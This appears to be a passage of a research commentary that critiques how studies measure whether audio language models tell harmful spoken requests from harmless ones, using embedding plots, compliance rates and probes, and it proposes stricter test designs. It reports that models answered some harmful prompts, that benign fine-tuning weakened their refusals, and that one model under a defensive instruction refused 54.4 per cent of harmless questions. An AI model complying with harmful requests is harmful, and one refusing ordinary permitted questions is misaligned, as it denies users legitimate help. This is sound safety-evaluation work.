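Comparing the plots supports their explanation. Sentence-BERT has no access to the sound and should represent the meaning of a request better than WavLM. If harm were the main cause of the separation, Sentence-BERT should separate the groups at least as well. Mallat and colleagues also showed that WavLM's embeddings can be used to distinguish synthetic from natural speech quite accurately.

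A simple test would be to synthesise a few hundred SD-QA questions with the same engine and add them to the WavLM plot. If they landed among the harmful prompts, the synthesiser would be the likely cause of the separation. If they landed among the natural recordings of harmless questions, the separation would have to come from the words.

Even then, the prompts might separate for reasons other than harm. SD-QA contains factual questions such as "When was the polio vaccine developed?", whereas many AdvBench prompts are commands that begin with "Write" or "Provide". The Sentence-BERT plot removes the difference in sound but not the differences in form or topic. Adding harmless commands, such as "Write a recipe for bread", would show how much the form matters.

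### Overlap in a model that refuses

Harmful and harmless speech overlap in the Whisper plot, which Roh and colleagues interpret as a sign that the two occupy overlapping regions "from the model's perspective". But the two groups of recordings also differ in wording, grammatical form and sound source. Whisper's vectors must contain information about the words, or it couldn't transcribe them. Since the plot doesn't separate groups with such different words, the overlap can't show that the vectors lack information about harm.

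Qwen2.5-Omni provides a test of this because it passes Whisper's output directly to its language model. Before fine-tuning by Roh and colleagues, it complied with one of the 520 harmful prompts (0.19 per cent). The language model could therefore recover the information it needed to refuse from Whisper's vectors, even though their averages looked mixed in the plot.

Averaging may explain part of this, because it discards word order, which the language model still receives. The model can also use differences too small to show in a t-SNE plot.

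The low compliance rate alone doesn't prove that the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests, because a model that refused all synthetic speech would have the same score. Two other studies make that explanation unlikely. In tests by Foo and Lee, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful prompts and answered at least 80 per cent of the harmless ones, with the same synthetic voice used for both. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it refused none of the harmless questions, and their combined score implies that it refused about 44 per cent of the harmful counterparts.

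That last figure also shows that the model's refusals are less reliable than the AdvBench result suggests. Results for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni vary widely:

| Study | Harmful prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | 0.19% |
| Yang and colleagues | 350 questions, with a written instruction to give detailed steps | 10.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 250 questions from the same source, with the same instruction | 42.0% |

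The last two studies used different synthesisers and different automatic judges. Lin and colleagues had people check 500 answers from five models. Of the 226 answers that the judge had labelled harmful, people considered 43 harmless, so an overly strict judge probably explains only part of the difference. Lin and colleagues also suggest that AdvBench prompts are easier to refuse because they are often used in safety training. The 0.19 per cent figure therefore shows that the distinction was recoverable for these prompts, but not that the model recognises harmful requests in general.

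Distances between individual recordings can mislead in the same way as the plot. In Whisper's embeddings, the question about the polio vaccine had a cosine distance of only 0.015 from a request for help hacking into a company's network. A question about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chilli paste, had a distance of 0.000 from a request about insider trading.

The gochujang question came from another dataset, which the researchers had voiced with a different synthesiser. They suggest the distance is zero because some synthetic voices produce identical features in Whisper. The full sequences can't be identical if Whisper can transcribe both sentences correctly, but their averages can be so close that the distance rounds to zero.

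A small distance means little if all the distances are small. For the SD-QA questions, the distance to the nearest harmful prompt ranged from 0.014 to 0.038, which corresponds to angles of about 10 and 16 degrees. Even "What language is spoken in Monaco?", one of the furthest questions, was therefore close to a harmful prompt. This could be because all the embeddings share a large component, which centring would remove. The typical distance between two harmless questions would be a useful comparison. If it is also about 0.02, the distance between the vaccine question and the hacking request is not unusual.

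Distances from different encoders can't be compared either. In the text embeddings, a factual question about the 9/11 attackers was 0.409 away from its nearest harmful prompt, which was about terrorists infiltrating a government agency. Although the two share a topic, this distance is more than ten times the largest SD-QA distance in the audio embeddings.

### A change that no encoder plot could show

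Roh and colleagues also fine-tuned three audio language models on harmless spoken questions and found that this often weakened their refusals. The training changed only the language model and left the encoder fixed, so each recording produced the same encoder vectors before and after. A t-SNE plot of those vectors, made with the same settings and seed, would be identical for a model's safer and less safe versions.

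The fine-tuned models could still do a spoken reasoning test. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 59.5 to 60.2 per cent, while Kimi-Audio's fell from 63.7 to 58.4 and Audio Flamingo 3's from 52.5 to 48.5. In the two models whose internal vectors the researchers examined, a signal associated with refusal weakened in the late layers of the language model. This measure is fragile for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the researchers defined it by comparing 519 refused prompts with the only prompt the model had answered.

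The paper concludes that the models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. The fixed encoder shows only that the same information still reaches the language model. A test that added a written instruction to refuse harmful requests supports the conclusion better. With that instruction, compliance with the AdvBench prompts fell to at most 0.58 per cent in all three models, so the models could still refuse these prompts.

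However, the instruction may have made the models refuse more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless. When Lin and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-Omni a different defensive instruction, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmless questions. Roh and colleagues don't report how often their models refused harmless requests when given the instruction. That rate would show whether the models were still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

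A plot for tracking such changes needs vectors from the language model. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) describes an alternative to judging t-SNE overlap by eye, which is to measure each input's position along two directions in the language model's embeddings. One direction is associated with refusal of written requests, and the other with the shift that occurs when similar content arrives in another form, such as speech. Researchers can compare these positions before and after training.

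### Both classes in the same voices

In a test for separation by harm, every voice should read both harmful and harmless requests. Foo and Lee came close to this design by pairing 588 harmful prompts from 14 categories with harmless prompts about the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how security teams contain it. The same synthetic voice read both prompts in each pair.

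At every layer the researchers tested in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model, their measure ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 99.7 per cent of the time. The wording might explain this, though the voice can't. The harmless prompts followed templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands. In a related test of how the distinction affects refusal, the effect shrank by about three quarters when the researchers used naturally worded harmless prompts. They also tested only synthetic speech.

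Rewording each harmful question, as Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did, avoids templates but can introduce another shortcut. If the harmless versions often contain words such as "prevent" or "official", a model could separate the groups by vocabulary. A stricter design would vary alarming words independently of harm:

| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "How do I steal a car?" | "How do I read my neighbour's email without her knowing?" |
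| **Harmless** | "How do I kill a frozen program?" | "How do I read my email on a new phone?" |

Ten people each reading all 25 requests in every cell would produce 1,000 clips. The requests should have similar lengths and sentence forms. Background sounds should stay the same, since they can change whether a request is harmful, as in *AOR-Bench*. Having several synthesisers read the same requests would show whether the results also hold for synthetic speech.

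The researchers could look for each clip's nearest neighbours only among clips that have a different voice and differ from it in whether they contain an alarming word. A clip with an alarming word would then have 450 possible neighbours, half of them harmful. If harm had no effect on the embeddings, about 50 per cent of the nearest neighbours would match the clip in being harmful or harmless. A much higher share would be evidence of grouping by harm that neither voice nor alarming words could explain.

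To find out whether safety training in text has carried over to speech, the researchers would also need written versions of the requests. They could train a probe on the language model's vectors to distinguish harmful from harmless written requests, then test it on new spoken requests. Foo and Lee found that a distinction learned from written prompts largely carried over to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, though their harmless prompts were templated.

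The model's replies to the same clips would help locate a failure. If the probe works on speech but the model answers harmful spoken requests anyway, the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests but doesn't act on it. If the probe works only on text and the model refuses only written requests, the distinction has probably not carried over to speech in a form the model can use. In that case, mixed points in a plot of the spoken requests would reflect a failure to separate harmful speech from harmless speech, which is how safety researchers have often interpreted them.
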